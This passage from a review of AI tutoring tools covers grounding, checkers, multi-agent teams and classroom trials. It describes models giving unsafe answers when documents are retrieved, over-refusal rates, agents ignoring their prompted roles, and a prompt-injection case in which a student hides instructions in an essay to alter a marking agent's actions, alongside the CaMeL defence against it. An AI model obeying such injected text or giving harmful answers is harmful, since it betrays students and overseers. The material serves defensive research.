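Some of this decrease is welcome, because passages let a model answer questions it could not answer before. But the models also answered many questions for which the passages were insufficient, and often got them wrong. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any related text may make a model more confident. Even with sufficient passages, the models usually gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

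Blocking every answer that lacks sufficient passages would also block many correct ones. The best models were right 35% to 62% of the time with insufficient passages, through memory, a lucky guess or a partial clue. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency rating with the model's confidence in its own answer, and let the tool reply only if the combined score passed a threshold. This raised the share of correct answers among those it gave by 2% to 10%. A clinic could set a high threshold and accept more refusals, while a teacher looking for lesson ideas could set a lower one.

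In one experiment, models trained on examples where the right response was "I don't know" still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

All these models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at declining to answer. A school can easily test its own tool by removing the page that answers a question, asking the question several times, and counting how often the tool responds that it has no answer.

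### Retrieval and harmful requests

An and colleagues found that a model given reputable documents is often less safe than the same model without them. They asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs that a keyword search had picked from English Wikipedia. Eight of the models behaved very differently with retrieval, mostly giving many more unsafe replies. The table shows the share of unsafe replies for five of the 11 models, as judged by another model.

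| Model | No retrieval | Harmless passages | At least one harmful passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

Harmful passages made the problem worse, but only 5.3% of the searches returned any. About 82% of Llama 3 8B's unsafe replies followed harmless passages. Sometimes the model turned harmless information into harmful advice, as when one reply used a document about police using GPS trackers to explain how to evade pursuit. At other times, the model added dangerous information from its training, even though its instructions were to use only the documents.

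An and colleagues also tried an instruction that let the models use their own knowledge, and the rates of unsafe responses were nearly the same. This is fairly strong evidence that telling these models to use only the supplied documents did little to restrain them. The researchers suspect that safety training does not carry over well to summarising documents.

Gemma's low rates are misleading. It was poor at extracting information from documents, and it refused 22.2% of harmless questions too.

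Indira Saravanan and Fraser tried to separate the possible causes with 346 harmful questions. They compared replies without retrieval to replies with passages that contained the harmful answer, passages on the same topic without the answer, and passages on random harmless subjects. All five models gave the most unsafe replies when the passages contained the answer. When the passages covered the topic but lacked the answer, three models were about as safe as without retrieval, or safer, while Phi-4 was slightly less safe and Qwen 2.5 clearly less so. Random passages produced the safest replies, so extra text alone does not explain the unsafe replies.

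The newer test therefore supports the earlier finding for only some models. It also shows that a model's safety without retrieval poorly predicts its safety with retrieval, since Qwen 2.5 ranked third of the five models without retrieval but last when the retrieved passages contained the harmful answer.

This matters for schools because approved material often covers dangerous subjects. Chemistry, history and health courses may deal with explosives, terrorism and drugs, so a harmful question can retrieve an appropriate page on the topic. A supplier should therefore test its AI tutor with the school's own collection connected.

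Some refusals are also weaker than they look. When given random passages, models often replied that the documents lacked the information, without mentioning that the request was dangerous. That reply withholds dangerous information, but it doesn't help a pupil who asks about self-harm, and the model might answer the same question once somebody adds a relevant page.

Neither test covers the large commercial models now in use. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left commercial models out because the questions would have broken the companies' terms of service. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose only slightly with harmless passages, from 0.3% to 0.7%, which suggests that good safety training can prevent most of the problem.

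### Errors, gaps and politics in approved sources

A tool restricted to approved sources repeats the mistakes in them. If an approved textbook gives the wrong date for a battle, the model repeats it, and a checker that compares the reply with the textbook passes it. The passage also counts as sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition, which requires an answer to be plausible but not necessarily true. EduGuard's grounding score has the same limitation, because it measures agreement with the course material. But an editor can fix the answer for every pupil by correcting the textbook and updating the index, while a mistake that a model learned in training is much harder to fix.

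Gaps in the approved sources are harder to notice. The Government Digital Service designed GOV.UK Chat not to answer questions outside government guidance, and the chatbot sometimes gives a partial answer where the guidance is limited. For tax questions, a refusal is usually better than a guess, but in a school people may disagree about whether the gap should be there. If a ministry removes a famine from the history syllabus, pupils can still ask an open chatbot about it, but an AI tutor restricted to the curriculum may tell them the subject is outside the course.

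The people who run an official tool can also change what it will discuss. The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), the chatbot at first contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. It then stopped answering some political questions, including ones about past elections, though it still contradicted some of his other claims. Some people suspected that the administration had interfered. Anyone who first tried the chatbot after the change had no easy way to know that it used to answer those questions.

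Restriction is easiest to defend for questions with an official answer, such as a fee, a deadline or a laboratory safety rule, and harder to defend in history or literature, where pupils need to learn that informed people disagree. A school could give older pupils a collection with several conflicting accounts of the same event and have the tutor show who wrote each one. It could also publish a list of everything in the collection, with a date and reason for each removal, so that teachers and parents can see what it excludes.

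## Does separating roles reduce errors?

Approved course material can make an AI tutor more accurate, but it doesn't stop the tutor from giving away solutions. Builders can control this by having one part of the system set how much help a student may have, another write the reply, and another check it. This seems to work fairly well when the checker has its own sources and software can hold back a reply that fails the check. Simply adding more models often costs more and achieves less.

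### Three kinds of role separation

People use "role separation" for three arrangements, and each one protects against something different.

One way to separate roles is to give users different permissions, as GenAITEd Ghana does. The system enforces these limits, so they can stop a student from rewriting the tutor's instructions or reading a classmate's conversations, but they can't stop the tutor from giving the student a wrong sum.

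Another way to separate roles is to give different tasks to different models. A builder can write "you are a tutor" in one system prompt and "you are an examiner" in another, but these are only instructed limits, and the tutor may still start awarding marks. MALA's modules, each with its own system prompt, are separate in this sense. The limits become enforced when software gives each model only the tools its task requires. If only one model can write to the database of marks, the others cannot change a mark, whatever their prompts contain. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a stricter version, which turns an organisation's written policies into fixed rules and checks every use of a tool against them without calling a model.

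The third arrangement is a checker independent of the model that wrote the reply. As with Oak's moderation agent, software can enforce the block, but a model usually decides whether to block. The degree of independence varies, because the checker might be the same model with a new prompt, another company's model, a different type of model, or a program that recalculates the sums. The program is the most independent of these, but it can check only sums.

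### How EduGuard answers a question

EduGuard combines separate tasks with a separate checker. Suppose a student complains that a loop in their program never stops and asks whether Python is broken. The system takes seven steps:

1. **Classify the request.** EduGuard sorts it into one of six types, such as a question about a concept, a request for debugging help or a demand for the answer. It also looks for risky phrases like "write the full code". This request is for debugging help.
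2. **Retrieve course material.** The software finds five passages, in this case about loop conditions.
3. **Choose a permitted kind of help.** A selector picks an explanation, a hint, help with debugging, the correction of a misconception, or a refusal with guidance. Its choice depends partly on the instructors' rules, which mark some assignments "hint only".
4. **Write a draft.** Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, receives the question, the passages, the rules and the chosen kind of help.
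5. **Split the draft into claims.** "The condition is checked before each pass" would be one claim.
6. **Check each claim against the sources.** The software searches the course material again and finds three passages for each claim. DeBERTa, a small model trained to judge whether one text supports another, then estimates the probability that each passage supports the claim. The claim counts as supported if the best estimate is at least 0.65.
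7. **Release, regenerate or refuse.** If enough claims have support and another check finds no forbidden solution, the student receives the reply with a question to think about. Otherwise, Llama rewrites the draft once, using the checker's feedback. If the new draft also fails, the student gets a refusal with guidance on what to try next.

The test in the last step uses the share of unsupported claims:

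U(y) = N_unsupported(y) / N_claims(y)

Here y is the draft, and by default EduGuard accepts it only if U(y) is 0.20 or less. Suppose the draft about the loop contains ten claims. Eight have a passage that scores at least 0.65, while the best scores for the other two are 0.58 and 0.31. Then U(y) = 2/10 = 0.20, and the draft passes. If a third claim's best score had been 0.64, U(y) would have been 0.30 and Llama would have had to rewrite the draft.

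So a student can receive a ten-claim reply in which two claims have no support. Those two may still be true, since course notes leave out many true things. A reply with fewer than five claims needs support for all of them, because even one unsupported claim out of four gives 0.25, which is too high. The formula also counts every claim equally, so a serious mistake passes as easily as a trivial one. A clinic that adapted this design would probably want to require support for every claim about a dose.

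The selector's choice reaches Llama as text, so it is an instructed limit. Software enforces the release rule by doing the counting and holding back the draft, although it relies on DeBERTa's estimates.

### EduGuard's results

Hossain and colleagues tested the system on 600 questions written by two instructors and three teaching assistants. The set included 120 questions each about concepts, debugging, misconceptions and assignments, plus 60 attempts to extract answers and 60 questions in mixed Bangla and English. The table compares EduGuard with simpler tutors.

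| Tutor | Correct replies | Hallucination rate | Answer leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with a tutoring prompt | 84.2% | 14.9% | 22.7% |
| Llama with a tutoring prompt | 82.5% | 16.8% | 25.4% |
| Llama with plain retrieval | 84.8% | 10.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama with retrieval and assignment rules | 87.4% | 7.9% | 19.1% |
| Llama with retrieval and self-checking | 88.1% | 7.2% | 17.8% |
| EduGuard | 90.1% | 4.9% | 9.8% |

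Retrieval may not explain the whole rise in leakage from 25.4% to 31.2%, because the version with plain retrieval seems to have lacked the strong prompt about academic integrity that the version without retrieval had. The full system did much better than either, with larger gains on hallucination and leakage than on correctness.

Hossain and colleagues then removed or replaced one part at a time, which is the best evidence about what each part contributes.

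| Version | Correct replies | Hallucination rate | Answer leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full EduGuard | 90.1% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| No help selector | 86.1% | 7.5% | 27.0% |
| No assignment rules | 87.0% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| No checker | 86.8% | 10.0% | 13.2% |
| Llama checks its own work | 87.4% | 7.7% | 16.4% |

Without the selector, EduGuard leaked about as many answers as Llama did with only a prompt, even though the checker was still running. Checking claims against sources would not catch a solution copied from the lab instructions, because the course material fully supports it, so the system also has to decide how much help to give.

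The checker had its largest effect on hallucination. Having Llama check its own work cut the rate from 10.0% to 7.7%, while a separate checker, DeBERTa, cut it to 4.9%. The checker's independence may not explain the whole difference, because DeBERTa was trained for this kind of comparison and checks claims one by one, whereas a self-checking model criticises and revises its own answer. The 95% intervals for the two rates also overlap a little (5.6% to 10.1% and 3.4% to 6.7%).

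A builder can make the checker stricter by lowering the threshold of 0.20, but more good replies then fail. In the next table, over-refusal means EduGuard unnecessarily refused or rewrote a safe reply.

| Threshold | Hallucination rate | Over-refusal | Correct replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8% | 18.6% | 87.9% |
| 0.15 | 4.3% | 13.8% | 89.0% |
| 0.20 | 4.9% | 9.7% | 90.1% |
| 0.25 | 5.8% | 7.1% | 89.6% |
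| 0.30 | 7.0% | 5.4% | 88.8% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.10 reduces hallucination by only 1.1 percentage points and nearly doubles over-refusal. The over-refusal figure combines unnecessary rewrites, which a student may notice only as a short delay, if at all, with unnecessary refusals, which leave the student without an answer. A school choosing a threshold should ask for a separate rate for each.

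These results call for caution because Hossain and colleagues wrote their own benchmark and compared the thresholds on the same questions they used for the main results. They also admit that the leakage measure is partly circular, because it relies on instructors' labels for how much help is allowed, and EduGuard works from instructors' rules too. They tried to reduce this problem by also counting visible signs of leakage, such as complete runnable code.

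On 150 questions from public forums about CS50, Harvard's introductory programming course, EduGuard again did best, with 6.8% hallucination and 8.9% leakage. Its lead over the self-checking tutor was less certain there because the intervals for their hallucination rates overlapped (3.8% to 10.8% for EduGuard and 5.4% to 13.8% for the self-checking tutor).

Llama 3.1 8B was already an old, small model when the paper came out. A current model would probably make fewer unsupported claims, so the checker would have less to remove. The trial with students had only ten participants, too few to show whether the design helps people learn.

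Of the 110 remaining errors that Hossain and colleagues examined, 24% involved the behaviour of code, which a checker often cannot judge by comparing texts. To improve the checker, they suggest running the code. This would also make the checking more independent, because whether a program runs forever, for example, does not depend on what a language model predicts.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

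An extra check helps only if it catches errors that the other checks miss, and two language models, even from different companies, often miss the same errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. A more accurate checker may therefore share more of the generator's mistakes.

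A more recent test measured how much this weakens a vote. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two replies was better, then calculated how many independent judges their votes were worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Ten votes from small open models had a correlation of 0.206, which makes them equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5 independent judges. Three much stronger models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges.

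The strong models also made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. Suppose a tutor's model gets 80 of 1,000 questions wrong, and its checker misjudges 8% of the answers. If their errors are unrelated, the checker misses about 6 of the 80 wrong answers. If they fail together 7.7 times as often, it misses about 49 and catches only 31. These numbers aren't predictions, because judging pairs of replies is a different task from checking a tutor, but they show that a builder who assumes unrelated errors could greatly overestimate how many the checker will catch.

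A weak checker can be very independent and still lower the quality of the final decision. Adding five small open models to six strong ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on checking answers. They defined a checker's gain as the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share of all answers that are right. If a tutor is right 80% of the time and 88% of the answers its checker accepts are right, the gain is 8 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.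 This fits EduGuard's result with the self-checking Llama.

Gains were also consistently higher for mathematical and logical tasks than for some others. Checking a sum on a fractions worksheet gives a definite result, but a checker that is unsure of a historical date can do little without a source.

A different type of model does not guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make decisions and found that their errors were still correlated. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. So EduGuard's use of DeBERTa is sensible, but DeBERTa's different architecture may matter less than how it is used, which is to compare each claim with a passage.

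I think builders should worry less about which company made the checker and more about giving it tools or information the generator did not use. For the worksheet, that could be a calculator. For a question about a lab, it could be the relevant page of instructions or a test run of the code. Builders can measure the benefit by planting errors, as they can with human reviewers, provided the errors include mistakes the generator tends to make.

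### The cost of more agents

EduGuard's parts run in a fixed order, but many builders go further and set up teams of agents that plan, delegate and message each other. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,600 records from seven popular multi-agent systems. They identified 14 kinds of failure and grouped them into problems with specification, coordination between agents, and checking. Some agents disobeyed the roles in their prompts, as one would expect when limits are set by instruction, and some checkers reviewed the work only superficially. Redesigns brought gains of 9.4% and 15.6% but did not solve the problem.

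The best-known figures on how errors spread come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025), by Google researchers and colleagues. The paper compared single agents with four kinds of team across six sets of tasks. It reported that errors grew 17.2 times when agents worked separately and software joined their answers together, but only 4.4 times when a coordinating agent checked the work. These figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures caused, based on records of the agents' activity, so they don't mean that teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

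The effect on finished tasks was much smaller. Single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, agents working separately 37.0%, and teams with a coordinator 46.3%. The separate agents failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents (63.0% against 53.4%). The coordinated teams failed about as often as single agents but took nearly four times as many turns.

Results varied widely between the tasks behind these averages. In financial analysis, a coordinator raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time. In a planning task based on Minecraft, it lowered success from 56.8% to 28.2%. A single agent working alone could look up a recipe, fetch the material and make the object in three steps. The team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which everyone could already see, and used up its budget on messages. Most tutoring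 replies look more like the Minecraft task, since a good hint depends on everything the student has just written.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain part of the loss with a result from information theory:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Y is the correct answer, C is all the information available to a single agent, M is the message it passes to another agent, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Because M is made from C, it cannot reveal more about the answer than C does, and a short summary will often reveal less. For example, if a classifier passes on only "debugging, loops", the next model doesn't receive the line with the mistake. EduGuard avoids this particular loss by sending the student's question along with the chosen kind of help.

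In Tran and Kiela's experiments, a single agent matched or beat teams of agents on questions that combine several facts, when both were allowed the same amount of reasoning and that amount was not very small. The theory is consistent with teams doing better when a single model uses its information badly, as can happen with very long or cluttered documents. A team might help in those cases by filtering the material first.

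Kim, Gu and colleagues also suggested that teams of agents tend to help only when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time. Yang and Shi (2026) tested this rule in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, using simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. In their team, one agent talked to the customer, another looked up and changed records, and a third advised on company policy. Across about 7,950 conversations, they compared this team with a single agent that used the same model and had a comparable budget.

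The team's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's (95% interval 12 to 44). It was also lower, by 13 and 22 points, in the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit. Without a limit on its budget, the team at best matched the single agent, while producing 5.5 times as much text.

The team also did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the records, although only one agent could make them. That agent had to carry out orders and could not refuse them. Restricting who can act therefore gives little protection if the agent allowed to act does whatever another agent asks. Yang and Shi designed a version whose policy adviser could veto an order or a message, which is closer to EduGuard's checker, but they did not test it here.

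Their team also had an avoidable handicap. The planning agent could not see the tool descriptions, and about three quarters of its instructions to change a record did not go through exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not rerun the full experiment with it. Using a different model to simulate the customer also turned one tie into a 10-point win for the team.

More agents help with some large jobs. In *Agensh* (2026), going from one agent to 128 raised the average share of tests passed on five long software tasks from 19.3% to 28.8% within the same six hours. But the larger team could use far more computing in that time, and the single agent's low score left plenty of room for improvement. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that more elaborate teams were no more consistent when they repeated a task. This is a serious weakness for a school that wants two pupils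 with the same question to get equally good help.

EduGuard looks like an exception to the 45% rule, because Llama with a prompt was already right 82.5% of the time and the extra parts still improved on that. But those parts do not go back and forth to agree on an answer. Each does one narrow task, the checker has its own passages, and software can stop the reply. EduGuard also uses more computing per question, since a ten-claim draft requires up to 30 comparisons with passages and perhaps a rewrite. A fairer comparison would give the simpler tutor the same computing, for example by having it write several replies and choose the best supported one.

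### Keeping untrusted text away from the tools

Role separation can also stop an attack hidden in a document. Suppose a college uses an AI agent to mark essays and email the results, and a student hides instructions to the agent in an essay. In CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model that plans the work never sees the essay. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that this model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. Another model, which cannot use tools, reads the essay and returns a value, such as a mark. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracking where each value came from and who may read it. The hidden instructions cannot add a step to the program, such as emailing the whole class's marks to the student, but they can still change a value, so the student might get a higher mark. CaMeL also reduces the number of tasks agents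 complete. According to *NOMOS*, agents completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL in its headline test, compared with 84% without it, and the loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points depending on the model. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that the protection can fail when several protected agents work together, because one agent may pass on untrusted text that the next treats as an instruction. Their extended version also keeps instructions and untrusted text separate between agents. It stopped every attack in their test, with a modest drop in completed tasks for the strongest models.

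## Do safer tools lead to safer use and better learning?

Hallucination and leakage rates measure what an AI tutor writes, but a school also needs to know what pupils do with the tutor's answers. A pupil can copy a correct answer without learning anything, or ignore a good hint and open another chatbot. In the best-known experiment, guardrails removed most of the harm that a plain chatbot did to learning, but pupils with the guarded tutor did no better in the exam than pupils who had only their books.

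### A trial in Turkish mathematics classes

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. About fifty classes each had four 90-minute sessions, which covered roughly 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils worked on practice problems, then sat a closed-book exam with very similar questions. The practice and exam scores both counted towards their grades.

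The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups, which differed only in the help pupils had during practice:

- **Control:** textbooks and course notes, with no laptop.
- **GPT Base:** a chat window much like ChatGPT, running on GPT-4. Its system prompt contained the problem and told the model to act as a tutor and follow the pupil's instructions.
- **GPT Tutor:** the same window and model, with a much longer prompt for each problem.

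The main analysis covered 839 pupils. The table gives scores out of 100, with the researchers' estimated effects added to the control group's average.

| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged. The 17% is a rough estimate, since the standard error implies a loss of about 3% to 30%.

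A preprint of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes examples of both prompts. One problem was to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Tutor's prompt contained the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the four steps to reach it. Teachers had also listed likely mistakes, such as giving the slope as 2 instead of 2/3, and how to respond to each. The model was instructed to ask for the pupil's own work before helping, to start with as little information as possible, and never to give the full solution. No separate checker enforced these instructions.

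The teachers' solutions mattered because GPT-4 often got these problems wrong. When the researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 problems, it was right only 51% of the time.

The two chatbots therefore differed in accuracy as well as in how readily they gave answers, and the trial did not test these differences separately. Bastani and colleagues think that giving answers caused most of the harm. If GPT Base's mistakes had misled pupils, those who used it should have done especially badly on exam questions that matched the problems it often got wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this for reasoning errors, and only a weak one for arithmetic errors. Pupils with GPT Base also mostly just asked for the answer. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, but this would give pupils more reason to copy its answers.

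### Avoiding harm and improving learning

Whether GPT Tutor helped pupils depends on what a school would use instead. The GPT Tutor group scored 5.0 points higher in the exam than the GPT Base group and 0.4 points lower than the control group. The standard deviation, which measures how widely pupils' scores vary, was 27.7 points, so the differences were 0.18 and about −0.01 standard deviations.

The first figure is relevant to a school whose pupils already use a plain chatbot in class. The second is more relevant to a school deciding whether to introduce AI, and it gives no reason to expect better exam results. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns against reading the guarded group's result as a gain in learning.

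The standard error is consistent with GPT Tutor having lowered exam scores by up to 9% or raised them by up to 7% relative to the control group, so the result does not prove that the tool was harmless. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) therefore treats the trial as suggesting, but not establishing, that better design can reduce the harm.

Practice scores were a poor guide to learning in this study. Pupils with GPT Tutor got more than twice the control group's marks during practice but did not score detectably higher on the exam. A supplier that tells a school how many exercises its pupils completed correctly with help is reporting something close to these practice scores.

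### Open chatbots in later trials

Access to an ordinary chatbot does not always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half the laboratory groups could use any AI tool. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students in these groups scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

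Of the students who used ChatGPT, 61% asked it to explain things or otherwise worked with it, 9% had it do the work, and 27% did both. The 9% who had it do the work submitted highly rated essays, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than the control group's. Students chose how to use ChatGPT, so this comparison cannot show that their way of using it caused the difference.

The two groups also spent about the same time studying, which is unusual outside a laboratory. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with ChatGPT finished one task in 5.9 minutes on average, while those without it took 11.4. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the tasks, against 69% for the other group, but 39% on a memory test 48 hours later, against 52%. A chatbot that makes each minute of study more useful can still reduce learning if students stop much sooner.

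### Guarded tools against open ones

Several trials have compared a guarded or structured tool with one that answers more freely, and their results conflict. Contractor and Reyes summarise the trial by Bassner and colleagues. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford University review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, covers the Fütterer and Rotter trials.

| Trial | What the guarded version did | Learning compared with the freer version |
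|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, Turkish high school | Gave hints based on teachers' solutions | Better |
| Rotter and colleagues, Spanish university | Decided whether and when students could use AI | Better |
| Fütterer and colleagues, German pupils in grades 7 to 9 | Added prompts about motivation or study strategies | No significant difference |
| Bassner and colleagues, programming students | Guided students step by step | No clear difference |
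| Cao and colleagues, American college students | Gave encouragement and hints before the answer | Worse |

In the Spanish study, as in the Turkish one, students with the guarded version did better than those with unrestricted AI but no better than those without AI.

The last and most surprising result in the table is that students given hints first learned less than students given the answer after their first attempt. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback*, gave 199 college students, recruited online, 13 tasks about combining words and pictures in teaching materials. After a first attempt, half the students received the correct answer with an explanation. The others received encouragement and a hint, and saw the answer only if they continued to struggle. Students given hints first found the feedback more encouraging and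 better for their independence. The encouragement itself seemed to help, but repeated submissions of the same task cancelled out this benefit.

This conflicts with the Turkish trial less than it seems to, because Cao and colleagues' students had to attempt each task before they saw an answer, whereas GPT Base would give one to a pupil who had not started. A tutor should probably require a real attempt and then explain the solution fairly quickly. England's product standards permit a full solution after a genuine attempt, but a strict hints-only rule would forbid it. Under such a rule, a low leakage rate would be a poor measure of how well the tutor teaches.

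Walker and colleagues offer another explanation. The Turkish tutor used guidance that teachers had written for each problem, while the German and American tools relied on general prompts or hints written by AI. If they are right, a school gets more from a teacher's list of common mistakes than from a general instruction to be encouraging.

Some trials changed what pupils had to practise instead of limiting the answers they could get. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) added an AI tutor to a mathematics platform for American middle-school pupils. According to Walker and colleagues, the tutor produced a significant gain on practised material only when pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Software can enforce that rule without judging whether a hint gives too much away. But the gains on a later test were only marginally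 significant.

Chung and colleagues, including Hamsa Bastani from the Turkish trial, gave 770 Taiwanese high-school students the same AI tutor for a five-month programming course. When the software chose problems to suit each student, students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an unaided exam than those who followed a fixed order. This is evidence for tailoring problems to students, but because both groups had the tutor, the trial didn't test whether having one helps.

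Walker and colleagues' collection contained 1,686 papers by the end of June 2026, but only 52 gave strong evidence of cause and effect. Many of the others only describe how people use AI. Of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 were experiments or close substitutes, and 32 of those met the reviewers' standard. A language model did the first screening, so it may have rejected some good papers.

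According to the review, AI seems better for learning when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, although neither use helps consistently. Educational tools do not always beat general chatbots. Most of the new studies involved students beyond school age, and the evidence does not show whether any gains last.

### When students use another chatbot

In the Turkish trial, the laptops opened directly to the researchers' tool, and a teacher and a technician made sure nobody used another website. At home, a pupil who dislikes hints can open ChatGPT instead.

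Many students remove restrictions when they can. Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave 885 programming students a tutor that would not write code for them and a "See Solution" button that switched this restriction off (*Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*). Half pressed the button for at least one of three problems, and 14% pressed it for all three. Students in the lowest quarter of the class were twice as likely as those in the top quarter to use it every time.

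Students' reasons for using the button included being stuck, curiosity and lack of time. But apart from those who began on the first day, students who started early were about as likely to use it as those who started at the deadline. The course had told students they were welcome to use the button, so half is not an estimate of how many would break a rule. Kapoor and colleagues worry that strict guardrails may drive students to unrestricted chatbots, but did not measure this.

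Students also resist guidance inside restricted tools. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) analysed 500 conversations and found answer-seeking rates of 92.0% on an unrestricted platform and 66.5% on restricted ones. Students ignored the tutor's guidance 49.0% of the time and reworded their questions to avoid it 20.8% of the time. The platforms had different users and purposes, so restriction may not explain the gap in answer-seeking.

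A school tool's records cannot show how many students leave for another chatbot. *Evaluating AI-Powered Learning Assistants in Engineering Higher Education* (2025) acknowledges that its logs missed any use of ChatGPT elsewhere. A student who tries the school's tutor once, gets a hint and finishes the assignment in ChatGPT would appear in such logs to have used the tutor briefly and appropriately.

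*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses an indirect measure. It compares text problems, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which were harder to transfer. The data cover millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over almost three years after ChatGPT's release. According to Walker and colleagues' summary, students began to spend less time on the text problems than on the graph problems, and did relatively worse on text problems in supervised tests. The most likely explanation is that students used outside chatbots, although nobody observed them doing so.

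None of these figures shows that restriction sends students to outside chatbots. ChatGPT is free and familiar, and many students would use it whatever the school provided. Economy for Everyone cites a survey in which 66% of American teenagers used AI for schoolwork, with little difference between schools that banned it and those that did not. The report is second-hand, but it suggests that a school's rules have limited influence on what students do at home. To measure the effect of restriction, researchers could randomly assign classes a guarded or an open tutor, then compare their use of outside chatbots.

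Switching reduces the benefit that a trial of a single tool appears to promise. Suppose a guarded tutor beats a plain chatbot by b points when pupils use nothing else, and pupils do a share p of their practice in a plain chatbot anyway. If the harm is proportional to use, the benefit in ordinary life is:

Benefit = b × (1 − p)

If pupils do 40% of their practice elsewhere, the 5-point benefit from the Turkish trial falls to 3 points. It would fall further if the pupils most likely to switch were also the ones most harmed by copying, which Kapoor and colleagues' results make plausible. A school tutor may also protect pupils better than having none if they like it enough to use it instead of ChatGPT at home. The Turkish trial could not measure this benefit.

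Teachers sometimes leave a protection off as well. The platform behind EduWild has a setting that discourages direct answers, and Liu and colleagues found it on in only 8 of the 35 chatbots that educators deployed. Many of those chatbots answered questions about courses or helped with tasks, so the setting would not have suited all of them.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 and promised stronger safety protections. It runs inside the ordinary product as a set of prompts, filters and settings for accounts known or suspected to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by the American children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, is based on more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them from before the launch. The group rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

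Its homework results are the most relevant to learning. Study mode is supposed to guide students with hints and questions, and it usually did when testers went along with it. But ChatGPT often displayed a menu that included "Show me the answer". This option appeared in 43% of responses to a 13-year-old's account with parental Study Hours on, and in 90% of responses to a 17-year-old's account in Study mode.

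Parents can use Study Hours to make new chats start in Study mode at certain times. The feature puts "@study" at the start of each message, but a teenager can delete it. When testers deleted it, ChatGPT completed every assignment. Parents may mistake Study Hours for an enforced limit.

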